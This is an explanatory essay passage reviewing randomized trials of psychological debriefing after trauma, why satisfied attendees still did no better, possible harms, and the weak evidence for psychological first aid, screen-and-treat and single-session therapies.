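Another explanation for the bad results was that the sessions were badly timed. Stileman and Jones repeat earlier reviewers' warning against debriefing people too soon after an event, but the one randomized comparison of early and late debriefing suggests the opposite.

Campfield and Hills (2001) studied 77 employees of shops, hotels, petrol stations and similar businesses who had been through a robbery without guns or physical injury. They assigned 36 to CISD within ten hours and 41 to CISD after more than 48 hours. Rose and colleagues report that two weeks later, the early group averaged 6.9 on a scale of PTSD symptoms and the late group 33.1. This difference of about two and a half standard deviations is many times larger than any effect in the other randomized trials, and psychological treatments hardly ever produce differences of that size. The employees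 rated their own symptoms and knew when their session was. The reviewers also found no account of how the researchers hid the assignments from the people recruiting participants.

Other trials don't support such a strong effect. Most of the Oxford patients had their session within two days and the Cardiff patients had theirs after six days on average, and the results were poor in both trials. In the Cardiff trial, the delay ranged from two to 19 days and was not significantly related to how patients fared. Sessions two weeks after a miscarriage and up to a month after a violent crime did not reduce trauma symptoms either. The first ten hours could still be different, since hardly anyone else has tested them. But Campfield and Hills's trial had no group that went without a debriefing, so the gap could mean that early sessions helped, that late ones did harm, or some of each.

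## Why did debriefing feel helpful when it did not help?

In several trials, most people who attended a debriefing said it had helped them, but they later did no better than people who had not attended one. They may have been right that the session was kind or a relief. But neither they nor the debriefers could know how the attendees would have felt without it.

### High ratings and no benefit

*The influence of occupational debriefing on post‐traumatic stress symptomatology* (Carlier, Voerman and Gersons, 2000) followed 243 Dutch police officers after traumatic incidents at work. Debriefers met 86 of them 24 hours, one month and three months after the incident. The other 157, in two comparison groups, had no debriefing. All the groups had similar symptoms before the study and 24 hours after the incident. A week after the incident, the debriefed officers had more PTSD symptoms than the others,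 but by six months there was no difference. The debriefed officers were still highly satisfied with the debriefing.

The Cochrane reviewers classed this study as non-randomized, so the difference at one week may reflect existing differences between the officers who were debriefed and those who were not, although the groups' similar early scores make that somewhat less likely. The debriefed officers had three sessions and were no better off at six months, which is relevant to the complaint that debriefing was never meant to be a single session.

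The trials with new mothers were much larger and were randomized. Maternity hospitals had adopted debriefing in the belief that even an ordinary birth can be traumatic. *Randomised controlled trial of midwife led debriefing to reduce maternal depression* (Small, Lumley and colleagues, 2000) cites a survey in which 36 percent of health trusts in England and Wales had formal arrangements for debriefing and another 26 percent were planning them. The paper's own trial recruited 1,041 women at a Melbourne hospital who had given birth by caesarean section, forceps or vacuum extraction. Half of them had up to an hour of debriefing with an experienced midwife before going home. The session was less structured than CISD because each woman chose which parts of the birth to talk about.

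Six months later, 43 percent of the debriefed women called the session "very helpful", 51 percent called it "helpful" and 6 percent "unhelpful". But 17 percent of them scored as depressed, compared with 14 percent of the women who had usual care (OR 1.24, 0.87 to 1.77). The debriefed women also scored worse on seven of the eight scales of a general health questionnaire, though only one difference was statistically significant. When the researchers telephoned women who had not replied, they heard of eight more with depression, two from the debriefing group and six from the usual care group, which narrows the gap a little.

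Nearly all the debriefed women praised the session, but only they could rate it, so there was nothing to compare their ratings with. Small and colleagues also asked both groups how happy they were with their care in hospital after the birth. Twenty-nine percent of the debriefed women were "very happy", compared with 28 percent of the others, so the session made no visible difference even to their satisfaction with the hospital.

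The trial also shows how debriefing could have looked effective without a control group. An earlier survey had led the researchers to expect depression in 24 percent of women with usual care, and they hoped debriefing would reduce this to 16 percent. The rate in the debriefed group was 17 percent. With only that group's results, the researchers could have reported that they had almost reached their target, and that 94 percent of the women agreed the session had helped. But the rate in the control group, which had no debriefing, was 14 percent, already below the target.

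Small, Lumley and Toomey (2006), in *Midwife-led debriefing after operative birth*, wrote to the women again four to six years after the birth, partly because they were worried about harm. Among the 534 who replied, depression and general health did not differ between the groups. This is reassuring, as the researchers say, but only about half the women replied. Of those who had scored as depressed at six months, 43 percent of the debriefed women replied, compared with 52 percent of the controls. Chance could explain that difference, but the study could have missed a modest lasting effect in either direction.

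*Stress debriefing after childbirth* (Priest, Henderson and colleagues, 2003) tested something closer to Mitchell's method. In a randomized trial of 1,745 women in Perth who had given birth to healthy babies at term, trained midwives took half of the women individually through the seven phases of CISD within three days of the birth. Over the following year, 17.8 percent of the debriefed women and 18.2 percent of the controls had depression. The relative risk, which is one percentage divided by the other, was 0.99 (0.87 to 1.11), so debriefing prevented at most about one case in eight. Stress disorders were rare in both groups (0.6 and 0.8 percent), and there was no sign of harm.

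Two-thirds of the Perth women rated the session moderately or greatly helpful, 23 percent minimally helpful and 10 percent not at all helpful. These ratings look much less favourable than Melbourne's, but part of the difference may come from the questionnaires. The Melbourne women seem to have had three possible answers, two of them favourable, while the Perth women could say that the session had helped only minimally. Priest and colleagues took the ratings as a sign that debriefing might play a role in "the natural psychological processing of events around the birth". That is possible, but if this processing made no difference to symptoms at two, six or 12 months, it is hard to distinguish from the effect of a pleasant conversation.

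Only 31 of the 57 debriefed patients who completed the Cardiff burns trial gave an opinion of the session, and 16 of them (52 percent) found it "definitely useful." Bisson acknowledged that the outcome measures might have been too crude to detect subtle benefits, but thought it more likely that satisfaction does not track outcome well.

By 2006 there had been six childbirth trials, and the two smallest found a benefit. In both, depression was unusually common among the controls (55 and 32 percent). Small and colleagues suspected that in one of them, disappointment at not getting the session had raised the controls' scores. A later trial, *Effectiveness of midwife-led brief counseling intervention on post-traumatic stress disorder*, randomized 90 women whose births had been traumatic. Half had a counselling session within 72 hours and another by telephone four to six weeks later. At three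 months they had improved more than the controls on PTSD, depression and anxiety. This does not contradict the Perth result, because these women were selected for having had traumatic births and received a follow-up call. In 2023, *Single-session visuospatial task procedure to prevent childbirth-related posttraumatic stress disorder* still called midwife-led debriefing the main technique for preventing PTSD after childbirth, but described its efficacy as "unclear".

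### What the debriefers saw in Amsterdam

Sijbrandij, Olff and colleagues (2006), in *Emotional or educational debriefing after psychological trauma*, tested the emotional and educational parts of CISD separately. They randomly assigned 236 adults who had recently been through an assault or an accident to three groups. In the emotional debriefing group, participants gave the facts and their first thoughts, then reconstructed the event and their emotions in detail, with no teaching about symptoms. The educational debriefing group skipped the emotional phase and learned about stress symptoms and ways of coping. The third group had no debriefing. Clinical psychologists ran the sessions one-on-one, about two weeks after the event, for 45 minutes to an hour each.

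Interviewers who did not know which group a person was in rated 17 symptoms of PTSD, giving a total between 0 and 68. The average scores were:

| Time of interview | Emotional debriefing | Educational debriefing | No debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the session | 19.9 | 19.9 | 17.7 |
| 2 weeks after | 18.1 | 16.2 | 15.9 |
| 6 weeks after | 14.4 | 11.9 | 10.5 |
| 6 months after | 10.2 | 9.3 | 9.6 |

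A psychologist who ran the emotional debriefings and saw only the first column would have seen symptoms roughly halve, from 19.9 to 10.2. That fall is 0.8 times the spread of the first scores (a standard deviation of 12.2), which researchers would usually call a large effect. The psychologist would also have watched people weep, calm down and say thank you. After seeing all this, few psychologists would conclude that the session had done nothing.

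The last column shows that symptoms also fell without debriefing, from 17.7 to 9.6 (an "effect" of 0.74), so the fall after a session is no reason to credit the session. At most, the session could account for the 1.6 points by which symptoms fell further in the emotional group. Even that is doubtful, because the emotional group started 2.2 points higher by chance and still finished 0.6 points higher. With groups of this size, chance alone typically moves the gap at six months by about two points. Sijbrandij and colleagues adjusted for the different starting scores and found no reliable difference between the groups in PTSD symptoms (P = 0.33), anxiety or depression.

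The trial could have missed a small benefit. The researchers wanted 64 people in each group to detect a medium-sized effect, but by six months they could interview only 55 to 59 per group. PTSD was also rarer than they had expected, at about 5 percent. The people who were not debriefed still had four interviews with a psychologist about how they were, and the researchers suggest that these interviews may have influenced recovery in all three groups. If so, debriefing might do more for people who would otherwise have no one to talk to, but this trial could not show it.

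### How a useless session comes to look useful

Mistaking natural recovery for an effect of treatment is the largest error in the Amsterdam example, and therapists of all kinds are prone to it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Why Psychotherapy Appears To Work (Even When It Doesn’t)* describes how many psychological problems get better on their own while therapists sincerely credit something they did in therapy. The article reports work by the psychologist Scott Lilienfeld and colleagues, who listed this among 26 ways a treatment can look effective when it isn't.

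Regression to the mean can look like recovery even when nobody is recovering. Distress scores vary from day to day, so people who score very high were probably having a worse day than usual and will tend to score lower next time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group's average stays at 18 and the correlation between scores on two occasions is 0.6. People who scored 30 the first time will average 18 + 0.6 × (30 − 18), or about 25, the second time. When a whole fire crew attends a debriefing, its average need not regress, but the debriefer probably remembers the two or three people in the worst state, whose scores are the most likely to drop. If people turn to a service on their worst days, nearly all of them will show this regression. A randomized trial accounts for it because both groups regress.

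Gratitude may also have raised the ratings. An experienced midwife spent up to an hour with a woman who had just had an emergency operation, listened to her and took her seriously. Calling this "unhelpful" on a later questionnaire would be ungracious, and perhaps untrue, since the woman may be rating the midwife's kindness or the chance to get her questions answered. Both are good things for a hospital to provide, but the trial's aim was to lower the risk of depression.

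People may also judge the session too early. A debriefing ends with reassurance and a return to ordinary life, so its last minutes are probably among the calmest. Rose and colleagues describe a 1979 trial of counselling for relatives of seriously ill or injured hospital patients that measured outcomes only minutes after the session. Bisson counts it among the few randomized trials of a single session with a positive result. Among the Dutch police officers, debriefing would have looked harmful if measured only at one week and neutral if measured only at six months. Early judgement can't be the whole explanation, though, because the Melbourne women gave their high ratings after six months, when any good feeling from the session itself had presumably faded. Even then, they did not know how they would have felt without debriefing.

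Debriefers also rarely see the people who do badly. After a single session with no follow-up, someone who gets worse goes to a doctor or to nobody, while someone who is grateful may well say so at work. The trials also lost more of the debriefed people than of the controls. Voluntary services hear only from people who wanted to come. *Postnatal debriefing* reports that women valued talking to a midwife after birth, but that at one English hospital only a very small proportion took up the offer of a meeting. Even if those few rated it highly, their ratings would be weak evidence about the other women.

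A debriefer who does hear that someone got worse may have an explanation ready. Bisson cites a 1997 argument that a rise in symptoms after a debriefing is well recognized and probably part of normal adjustment, but notes that no evidence supports this argument. A debriefer who believes it can take both recovery and deterioration as proof that debriefing works. Confidence of this kind is common among therapists. Mindful's *Flawed Thinking* describes a 2012 study in which therapists in private practice placed their own effectiveness at the 80th percentile on average, although the average for all therapists has to be about the 50th.

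### How might debriefing do harm?

All of these errors could occur even if debriefing harmed no one. Researchers have proposed several ways it might cause harm, mostly to explain the bad results in Oxford and Cardiff. But those results may be due to differences in how badly the groups were injured, so debriefing may not have caused the harm that some of these proposals are meant to explain.

One proposal is that debriefing teaches people to expect symptoms. In the teaching phase, people hear about nightmares, jumpiness and poor sleep, which they may not have had. Rose and colleagues suggest that this could "medicalise" normal distress and even bring on symptoms in people who would have stayed well. Sijbrandij and colleagues mention the worry that it might "change heroes into patients". Their trial is the best test of the idea, and the result counts against it. The educational group, which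 was taught about stress symptoms, started with a higher average score than people who had no debriefing but finished with a slightly lower one (9.3 compared with 9.6).

This is not conclusive. The sessions took place two weeks after the event, when most people would already have noticed any symptoms they had. A warning on the second day might be more likely to make people expect symptoms. Everyone, including the control group, had also answered questions about all 17 symptoms of PTSD before the sessions began, which told them what to look out for. Any expectations these interviews created would have affected the control group too.

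A second proposal is that debriefing interferes with useful avoidance, such as trying to forget the event or keep it at a distance. If so, the people who were avoiding the most should do worst after an emotional debriefing. They did not in the Amsterdam trial, but only 29 people had high avoidance at the start, about ten in each group, so the trial could have detected only a very large effect.

There is less evidence about rumination, the brooding that is common in PTSD. An hour spent reconstructing an accident might give people more to brood over, but for now this is conjecture, because the Amsterdam interviews did not measure brooding. They covered intrusive memories, which differ from brooding in that they come to mind involuntarily, and the groups did not differ reliably on these (P = 0.058).

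Rose and colleagues suggest that people who are ashamed of something about the event might get worse when they have to describe it, particularly if they keep the shameful part to themselves. Their examples include losing bladder control on impact and blaming one's own character for what happened. Some evidence suggests that shame predicts PTSD, but that does not show that debriefing makes it worse. The situation can't be rare, since 43 of the 103 patients who completed the Cardiff study blamed themselves for their burns. The reviewers add that a facilitator would need considerable skill to notice hidden shame, and debriefers often had only brief training. They suggest that it may be safer to let people choose how much of the story to tell.

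The proposed explanation with the most support is that debriefing revives the fear and ends before it can subside. When therapists treat PTSD by having patients revisit the trauma over many sessions, distress may rise at first, but it falls as patients get used to the memory, a process called habituation. A single debriefing may raise distress without leaving time for it to fall, so the session becomes a second, smaller trauma. The results for the Dutch police officers fit this pattern. Those who were debriefed had more symptoms than the others a week after the incident, but the groups did not differ later.

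If the problem were simply a lack of time, longer sessions should do less harm. In Cardiff, patients who had longer sessions tended to have worse symptoms at 13 months (a correlation of 0.49), but they also tended to have worse symptoms before the session (0.47). Bisson attributes this to patients who felt fine having little to discuss and finishing early. Someone who looked only at the first correlation would wrongly blame longer sessions for the worse symptoms, much as debriefers wrongly credited their sessions when patients did well.

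Better evidence comes from the Amsterdam participants with high hyperarousal, meaning at least two of five symptoms: poor sleep, irritability, trouble concentrating, constant watchfulness and being easily startled. Six weeks after an emotional debriefing, they had more PTSD symptoms than similar people who had no debriefing (P = 0.005). The educational debriefing had no such effect, which suggests the emotional retelling was the cause. Sijbrandij and colleagues suggest that asking people who are already highly aroused to express their feelings may raise the body's stress response so much that it disrupts how the brain stores the memory. It may also make them feel less in control. The researchers measured neither the stress response nor memory, so this explanation is conjecture too.

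The finding is fragile. Only 59 people had high hyperarousal, about 20 in each group. With three kinds of early symptom, two kinds of debriefing and three follow-ups, there were 18 possible comparisons. If these were independent and debriefing had no effect, at least one P value of 0.005 or lower would still turn up about one time in 12. But the result is consistent with the one from Oxford, where the patients with the most symptoms at the start also did worst after a debriefing, and a panel of experts had suspected the same thing before the Amsterdam results appeared. The harm was still there after three years in Oxford but had gone by six months in Amsterdam.

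## What replaced debriefing, and has the replacement been tested?

Guideline writers dropped debriefing because it did not help, before researchers had settled whether it did harm. Many recommended psychological first aid (PFA) instead. PFA is early practical and social support that offers safety, calm and links to help. It does not press people to retell the event, the part of debriefing that researchers most suspected of causing harm. But organizations adopted PFA, as they had debriefing, before anyone had tested it properly on trauma survivors. Trials since then suggest that it brings a little relief on the day, but none has shown that it prevents PTSD.

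### How the advice changed

When the Cochrane reviewers called for an end to compulsory debriefing, single sessions were still "standard clinical practice" after traumatic events, according to *Single session debriefing after psychological trauma* (2002), a meta-analysis in the *Lancet*. In 2005, NICE advised that brief single sessions focusing on the traumatic incident "should not be routine practice", as quoted in PTSD UK's *NICE guidelines in the UK for PTSD*. The advice covered sessions given "to that individual alone", so a fire service that ran group debriefings could reasonably think it was exempt.

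NICE dropped these qualifications in 2018. March on Stress, a firm whose director, Neil Greenberg, sat on the guideline committee, reported that psychologically focused debriefing "is to be avoided" for both preventing and treating PTSD.

The World Health Organization (WHO) guideline page *Conditions related to stress* lists two recommendations from 2012 next to each other, one on debriefing and one on support based on the principles of psychological first aid (PFA). In guidance on children who had been sexually abused, WHO (2017) advised that debriefing "should not be used in an attempt to reduce the risk" of later stress, anxiety or depression. WHO (2019) repeated this sentence in its guidance on child maltreatment.

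In 2017, WHO made a strong recommendation against debriefing but rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. Firm advice can make sense despite weak evidence because a health service loses little by dropping a session that has no demonstrated benefit and might do harm. "Strong" describes how firmly WHO gives the advice and doesn't mean that researchers have proved debriefing harmful.

### Where debriefing survived

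Debriefing remained common among the emergency workers for whom Mitchell had designed it. *Peer Support and Crisis-Focused Psychological Interventions Designed to Mitigate Post-Traumatic Stress Injuries* (Anderson, Di Nota and colleagues, 2020) describes CISD as the most common crisis-focused psychological programme in fire, ambulance and police services. The review found 14 studies of such programmes published from 2008 to 2019, none of high quality. None of the five studies of CISD or similar sessions showed a lasting benefit. In one, 57 people who had attended a debriefing arranged by their employer reported more symptoms of PTSD five years later than colleagues who had not. The study did not assign attendance at random, so the people who attended may have been the worst affected to begin with.

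One hospital in the review had introduced the full CISM package. It offered the package to only a quarter of the staff who might have used it, and the researchers did not measure mental health, so the study cannot show whether CISM helped anyone.

Yim, Osswald and colleagues (2026), in *Review of the current evidence base for MHPSS in Emergencies*, a British Red Cross review of mental health support in wars and disasters, still list CISD for earthquake rescuers in China among "evidence-based approaches". In the next sentence they call the evidence for CISD contradictory and mention possible harm. The rescuers are probably those in the Wenchuan trial, in which ordinary debriefing had almost no effect. Being listed this way can keep a method respectable for years, particularly among readers who miss the caveat.

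Debriefing also survived because managers still wanted to do something for a crew after a bad night, and the trials of individual patients did not show what that should be. Waiting to see who stays ill has drawbacks. National Elf Service's *No evidence that medication can prevent PTSD in people exposed to trauma* points out that giving everyone the same help avoids the cost of screening, may carry less stigma and makes equal access easier. Other workplace programmes have not done clearly better. *Social Support Interventions and Post‐Trauma Psychopathology in High‐Risk Professionals* (2026) cites a large review that found no overall effect on PTSD symptoms from programmes for emergency and medical staff, including debriefing and PFA.

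### What a helper does in psychological first aid

Psychological first aid (PFA) dates from the Second World War, but interest in it revived after September 11, 2001, when organizations were looking for an alternative to debriefing. Two manuals became the standard models. The US National Child Traumatic Stress Network published a field guide with eight steps in 2006, and WHO and its partners published a simpler version in 2011 with three: look, listen and link.

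The hypothetical house fire from earlier can illustrate the eight steps. A neighbour has escaped from the house next door in her slippers and is sitting on the kerb, shaking. A Red Cross volunteer walks over.

1. Contact: the volunteer gives his name and asks whether she would like some company. She can say no.
2. Safety and comfort: he finds her a blanket and moves her away from the smoke, to where she can't see the stretcher.
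3. Calming: she is too upset to follow what he is telling her, so he suggests breathing out slowly a few times.
4. Needs: he asks what is worrying her most. It is her heart tablets, which are still in the house.
5. Practical help: he finds out which pharmacy is open and who can drive her there.
6. Connection: he lends her a phone to call her sister.
7. Coping: he tells her that she may sleep badly for a while, and what tends to help.
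8. Links: he writes down the number of the housing office and explains when she should see a doctor.

If she starts to talk about the child next door, he listens. He does not ask her what she saw.

In the WHO version, the volunteer looks for danger and for people in obvious distress, listens to what they need, and links them to family, information and services. WHO's Mark van Ommeren, quoted in UN News' *UN agencies release new guidelines on mental health care*, added that helpers should discourage people from "making rash decisions" just after a terrible event.

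The principles behind PFA come from a 2004 conference where the psychologist Stevan Hobfoll and a panel of experts tried to agree on what early help should do. Their paper appeared in 2007. Figueroa, Cortés and colleagues (2022), in *The ABCDE psychological first aid intervention decreases early PTSD symptoms*, list its five elements: a sense of safety, calm, efficacy (people's belief that they and their community can manage), connectedness and hope. In the example, the blanket and the move away from the smoke are for safety, the slow breathing is for calm, the call to the sister is for connectedness, and sorting out the tablets is for efficacy, since it gives the neighbour back some control. Hope is harder to turn into a step, and Wang, Norman and colleagues (2024), in *The Effectiveness and Implementation of Psychological First Aid as a Therapeutic Intervention*, found it the least developed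 of the five in the protocols they compared.

PFA differs from CISD most clearly in how it treats the story of the event:

| | CISD | PFA |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the talk | The team invites everyone and leads them through set phases | The helper offers company, and the person decides whether to talk |
| Retelling the event | Central: facts, thoughts, then the worst of it | The helper listens if the person brings it up, but does not ask for it |
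| Practical help | Little, apart from advice on coping | Central: shelter, medicine, transport, phone calls |
| Follow-up | The team says where to find more help | The helper connects the person to family and services |

Debriefing and PFA both tell people that their reactions are normal and teach them about stress. The Amsterdam trial found no harm from this kind of teaching, so PFA's designers probably had no strong reason to remove it. Neither session in itself provides for a check on how the person is doing a month later.

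People use the name PFA for very different things. Wang and colleagues found programmes that lasted from a single session to ten months and started anywhere from immediately after the trauma to two years later. After a fire and a typhoon in the Philippines, office workers received "PFA" in groups that included sharing their experiences, which sounds much like debriefing. Helpers in Israel worried about pushing people to share memories that the helpers would not know how to deal with. Dyregrov had complained that studies of debriefing used one name for very different kinds of session, and the same complaint now applies to PFA.

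### Expert agreement came before evidence

Supporters often describe PFA as "evidence-informed", meaning that its designers drew on research about how people recover from trauma. An "evidence-based" method would itself have been tested and shown to work. WHO commissioned Jonathan Bisson, who had run the Cardiff burns trial, and a colleague to review the evidence. Bisson and Lewis's *Systematic Review of Psychological First Aid* (2009) noted that attempts to prevent disorders after trauma had "yielded disappointing results". Evidence Aid's *Systematic Review of Psychological First Aid* (2015) summarizes their conclusion that there was no direct evidence that PFA worked, only indirect support for its principles. WHO published its guide two years after the review.

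In *A Systematic Literature Search on Psychological First Aid*, Dieltjens, Moonens and colleagues (2014) went through 11,237 references, examined 102 in full and found no solid evidence in any of them that psychological first aid is effective. They concluded that nobody could yet write evidence-based guidelines on which kinds of support help disaster victims most.

There is a reasonable defence of adopting PFA anyway. Figueroa and colleagues quote a description of it as "good common sense", the things that "sensible, caring human beings would do for each other anyway". Giving a blanket to someone who is cold needs no randomized trial, and help with the tablets can be judged by whether the neighbour got them. But PFA is also meant, according to the 2006 manual, to prevent long-term problems such as PTSD. Common sense is a poor guide to whether it does, since debriefing had seemed like common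 sense too.

Much of the early research on psychological first aid (PFA) studied the helpers rather than the people they helped. *The Effect of Psychological First Aid Training on Knowledge and Understanding* reports a randomized trial in Sierra Leone that assigned 129 health clinics to a one-day PFA course or no course. Six months later, the trained staff knew more about PFA (a standardized mean difference of 0.43) and described better responses to two written cases (0.38). These are process measures, and the training is useful only if PFA, given correctly, helps the people who receive it.

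### The trial in Chile

Figueroa and colleagues ran the most informative trial of PFA so far, in five emergency departments in Santiago in 2015 and 2016. Nurses told the research team when a patient or relative was in obvious distress after a life-threatening event, such as a heart attack or a car crash. The researchers excluded victims of assault and other deliberate violence. Three-quarters of eligible people declined to take part, which left 221.

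Half of the participants received a 30-to-60-minute version of PFA with five steps: active listening, breathing exercises, sorting out needs, referral, and education about trauma. The others received only the education about trauma, which took five to ten minutes. Psychology undergraduates delivered both versions after 16 hours of training, half of it on PFA.

Immediately afterwards, participants rated how they felt on a scale from 0 (much worse) to 10 (much better). The PFA group averaged 9.06, and the comparison group, which received a short talk and a leaflet, averaged 8.55 (SMD 0.30). Both groups felt much better, the PFA group slightly more so. But the PFA group also spent several times as long with an attentive student, so the half-point difference may be due more to the extra time than to the method.

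A month later, 23 of the 76 people the researchers could assess in the PFA group had PTSD (30 percent), compared with 18 of 75 in the comparison group (24 percent). The adjusted odds ratio was 1.39 (0.63 to 3.07). The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of PTSD, which was an optimistic effect to expect from an hour's conversation. The results show no sign that PFA prevented PTSD, but the trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit or a harmful effect.

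The paper's title says that PFA "decreases early PTSD symptoms", but this claim rests on much less data. Only 65 people came back for the interview at which the researchers measured symptoms. On a scale from 17 to 85, the PFA group averaged 36.3 and the comparison group 43.6. This difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for depression at the start (P = 0.092 before, P = 0.033 after). The diagnoses, which covered more than twice as many people, were slightly more common in the PFA group. At six months the two groups' symptoms were almost identical, although the researchers could reach only 91 of the original 221 people.

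Figueroa and Marin, in *Psychological first aid has been accumulating evidence of effectiveness and safety*, acknowledge most of these limits and disclose that they earn money from teaching the protocol. In their background, they write that trials found debriefing to increase PTSD, but the Cochrane review they cite does not establish this.

Figueroa's group tested psychological first aid (PFA) again in two emergency departments, where 166 people received either PFA or education alone (*The effect of a single session of psychological first aid*, 2024). After three months, the groups did not differ reliably in PTSD symptoms (P = 0.148) or depression (P = 0.201). But 52 percent had dropped out, and many people in the education group had also received parts of PFA, which would have made any real effect harder to detect.

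Some results were encouraging. Fewer people in the PFA group reported drinking more, using more drugs, getting into conflicts, or taking sick leave. With only 80 people left and many outcomes to compare, these findings need repeating before anyone relies on them. People who received more components and longer sessions also improved more, but session length was not randomly assigned, so this result is as hard to interpret as the opposite one in the Cardiff burns trial.

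### Relief on the day and PTSD later

Wang and colleagues found eight randomized trials of PFA, including the first Chilean trial. The table adds the second Chilean trial and separates results within the hour from later ones. One trial compared PFA with EMDR (eye movement desensitization and reprocessing), a treatment in which patients recall the trauma while making guided eye movements.

| Who took part | People | Compared with | Within the hour | Later |
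|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency patients and relatives, Chile | 221 | Education alone | Slightly more relief | No fewer cases of PTSD at 1 month; fewer symptoms then, but not at 6 months |
| Emergency patients, second trial | 166 | Education alone | – | No reliable difference in PTSD symptoms at 3 months |
| Crime victims, US | 172 | Usual services | – | No difference in PTSD symptoms over 4 months; better general functioning |
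| Injured children, US | 314 | Trauma education | – | Similar improvement in PTSD symptoms over 6 months |
| Soldiers after deployment, US | 126 | Assessment only | – | No difference in PTSD symptoms over 10 months |
| Residents of a community affected by crime, US | 105 | EMDR or stress management | – | All groups improved, fastest with EMDR |
| Children facing deportation, Israel | 99 | Drawing | – | Less anxiety and depression at 8 weeks; PTSD not measured |
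| Students shown a violent video, US | 119 | Group discussion | Less anxiety | PTSD not measured |
| Students who recalled a stressful event, US | 42 | Simple acknowledgement | Less anxiety after 30 minutes | PTSD not measured |

Psychological first aid (PFA) did better than the comparison in all three trials that measured relief within the hour. Two of these were laboratory experiments with students, and George Everly, who had helped Mitchell build Critical Incident Stress Management, worked on both. Beyond one month, no trial found fewer PTSD symptoms with PFA than with the comparison. None of the trials was large enough to rule out a small benefit, and Wang and colleagues judged all eight trials in their review to be at moderate or high risk of bias.

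Wang and colleagues draw a somewhat more favourable conclusion, partly because they recorded a "win" whenever PFA did better at the first measurement after the session. An effect that lasts an hour or a month counts even if it later disappears, so the first Chilean trial counts as a win for PTSD symptoms. They also cite a very large improvement among residents of the community affected by crime (effect size 1.38 at three months), but this is a before-and-after comparison from a trial with no untreated group.

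Another review, *We need to build the evidence* (Hermosilla, Forthal and colleagues, 2022), found 12 studies with 1,437 people, and only one was a randomized trial. The difference between one trial and eight probably reflects disagreement about what counts as PFA, since most of the eight had already appeared when Hermosilla and colleagues searched. All 12 studies suggested a benefit, as had nearly all the early studies of debriefing. Hermosilla and colleagues nevertheless contrast PFA's popularity with the "scant evidence" about outcomes. Yim and colleagues found no randomized trial of PFA in a disaster or a war, the setting for which it is best known.

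PFA is therefore only slightly better supported than debriefing was in 1995. Researchers have run some trials, have seen no sign of serious harm, and have a plausible reason to expect less harm than from retelling, but they have no evidence that PFA prevents PTSD. Developers are meanwhile extending it to software. *Psychological First Aid by AI* (2025) compares how ChatGPT-4 and Gemini deliver PFA in disaster scenarios.

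### Screen and treat

Perhaps debriefing and PFA fail to prevent PTSD because a single session is too little. The Cochrane review *Multiple session early psychological interventions for prevention of post-traumatic stress disorder* (Roberts, Kitchiner and colleagues, 2019) tested this idea using 27 randomized trials with 3,963 people. All the programmes had at least two sessions and began within three months of the trauma, and the trials enrolled people whether or not they had symptoms.

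At best, people offered these programmes were less likely to have PTSD three to six months later than people given usual care (a relative risk of 0.62, 0.41 to 0.93), but this result came from five trials with 758 people. There was no difference straight after treatment (1.06, 0.85 to 1.32), and only one small trial followed people beyond six months. Fifteen trials measured the severity of symptoms at three to six months and found a tiny difference (an SMD of −0.10, −0.22 to 0.02, where a negative number favours treatment). Roberts and colleagues concluded that "multiple session interventions aimed at everyone exposed to traumatic events cannot be recommended". None of the 27 trials reported on adverse effects, although the field had argued for two decades about whether debriefing did harm.

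An earlier version of the review, from 2009, included one trial with a sign of harm. In that trial, people with a psychiatric history were worse off six months after counselling than similar people who had not been counselled. Neil Roberts told Newswise at the time, "I don't want to overplay the risk of harm." Most of the programmes had made no difference. According to the National Elf Service, a 2022 Cochrane review of 13 trials found that the evidence did not support any medicine for preventing PTSD either.

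The alternative, called screen and treat, is to monitor survivors and treat only those whose symptoms persist. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people survive a disaster, that 100 of them would develop lasting PTSD, and that ten sessions of therapy each would prevent half of these cases. Treating everyone takes 10,000 sessions and prevents 50 cases. Now suppose a questionnaire after a month identifies 200 people, including 80 of the 100. Treating them takes 2,000 sessions and prevents 40 cases, and any side effects are limited to those 200 people. However, the questionnaire misses 20 people who needed help.

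NICE recommends a version of this. For people with mild symptoms in the first month, it suggests active monitoring, with a follow-up contact within a month. After a major disaster, it asks planners to consider a brief screening questionnaire at one month for people at high risk. For adults with clinically important symptoms, it recommends trauma-focused cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), even within the first month. This usually takes 8 to 12 sessions, in which patients go over the memory of the trauma, work on what it means to them, and learn to stop avoiding reminders of it. NICE therefore supports revisiting the trauma early, but only for people who already have clinically important symptoms, and as part of a course of therapy rather than in a single session.

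Screening does not make a weak treatment effective, though. Skogstad, Hem and colleagues (2015), in *Nurse-Led Psychological Intervention After Physical Traumas*, trained emergency nurses in Oslo to help injured patients who scored above 20 on the Impact of Event Scale. After three months, the patients' average score fell from 41.1 to 28.6, which would have looked like a success without a comparison group. With usual care it fell from 35.4 to 26.2, and the difference between the groups was not significant. Because of regression to the mean, a service that selects high scorers needs a comparison group as much as any other.

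Screening also depends on finding people again. Figueroa and colleagues could not trace nearly a quarter of their participants after one month, even though they had phone numbers for everyone and paid people to attend.

### When one session does help

The failure of debriefing made many researchers wary of single sessions in general, but the evidence outside trauma is more encouraging. *Leveraging the Single-Session Intervention approach to address psychological distress* (O'Neill, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes structured programmes designed to work in one meeting or one sitting at a computer. Most have the person practise a single technique from an established therapy, such as solving one problem step by step or planning an enjoyable activity.

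In 2025, Jessica Schleider and colleagues published the largest summary, covering 24 systematic reviews and 415 trials. Twenty of the reviews reported a benefit for mental health or for people's use of services. Two found single sessions no better than usual care, and two had too few studies to tell. These counts do not show how large the benefit is, and some trials had no control group. Studies with shorter follow-up found better results. Schleider and colleagues therefore see single sessions as an addition to longer treatment, and O'Neill and colleagues suggest a booster session after a few months.

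One of the reviews covered 18 randomized trials of single-session treatments for anxiety, many of which had people face what they feared. The treatments did better than no treatment and about as well as longer courses. Another review covered eight studies of crisis sessions in emergency departments for people with suicidal thoughts, in which a clinician typically helped the patient write a plan for staying safe. Patients were more likely to take up follow-up care, but the effect on their immediate symptoms was mixed.

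A single session can even work for PTSD, at least in people who already have it. *Psychological interventions for adult earthquake-related post-traumatic stress disorder* (2025) describes a trial in which Başoğlu and colleagues taught earthquake survivors, in one session, to face situations they had been avoiding. The aim was to give them a sense of control over their fear. Their PTSD symptoms fell much more than those of people on a waiting list (SMD 0.94 in favour of treatment). The survivors kept practising on their own, so the treatment did not end with the session. A waiting list is a weak comparison, but natural recovery cannot explain the difference.

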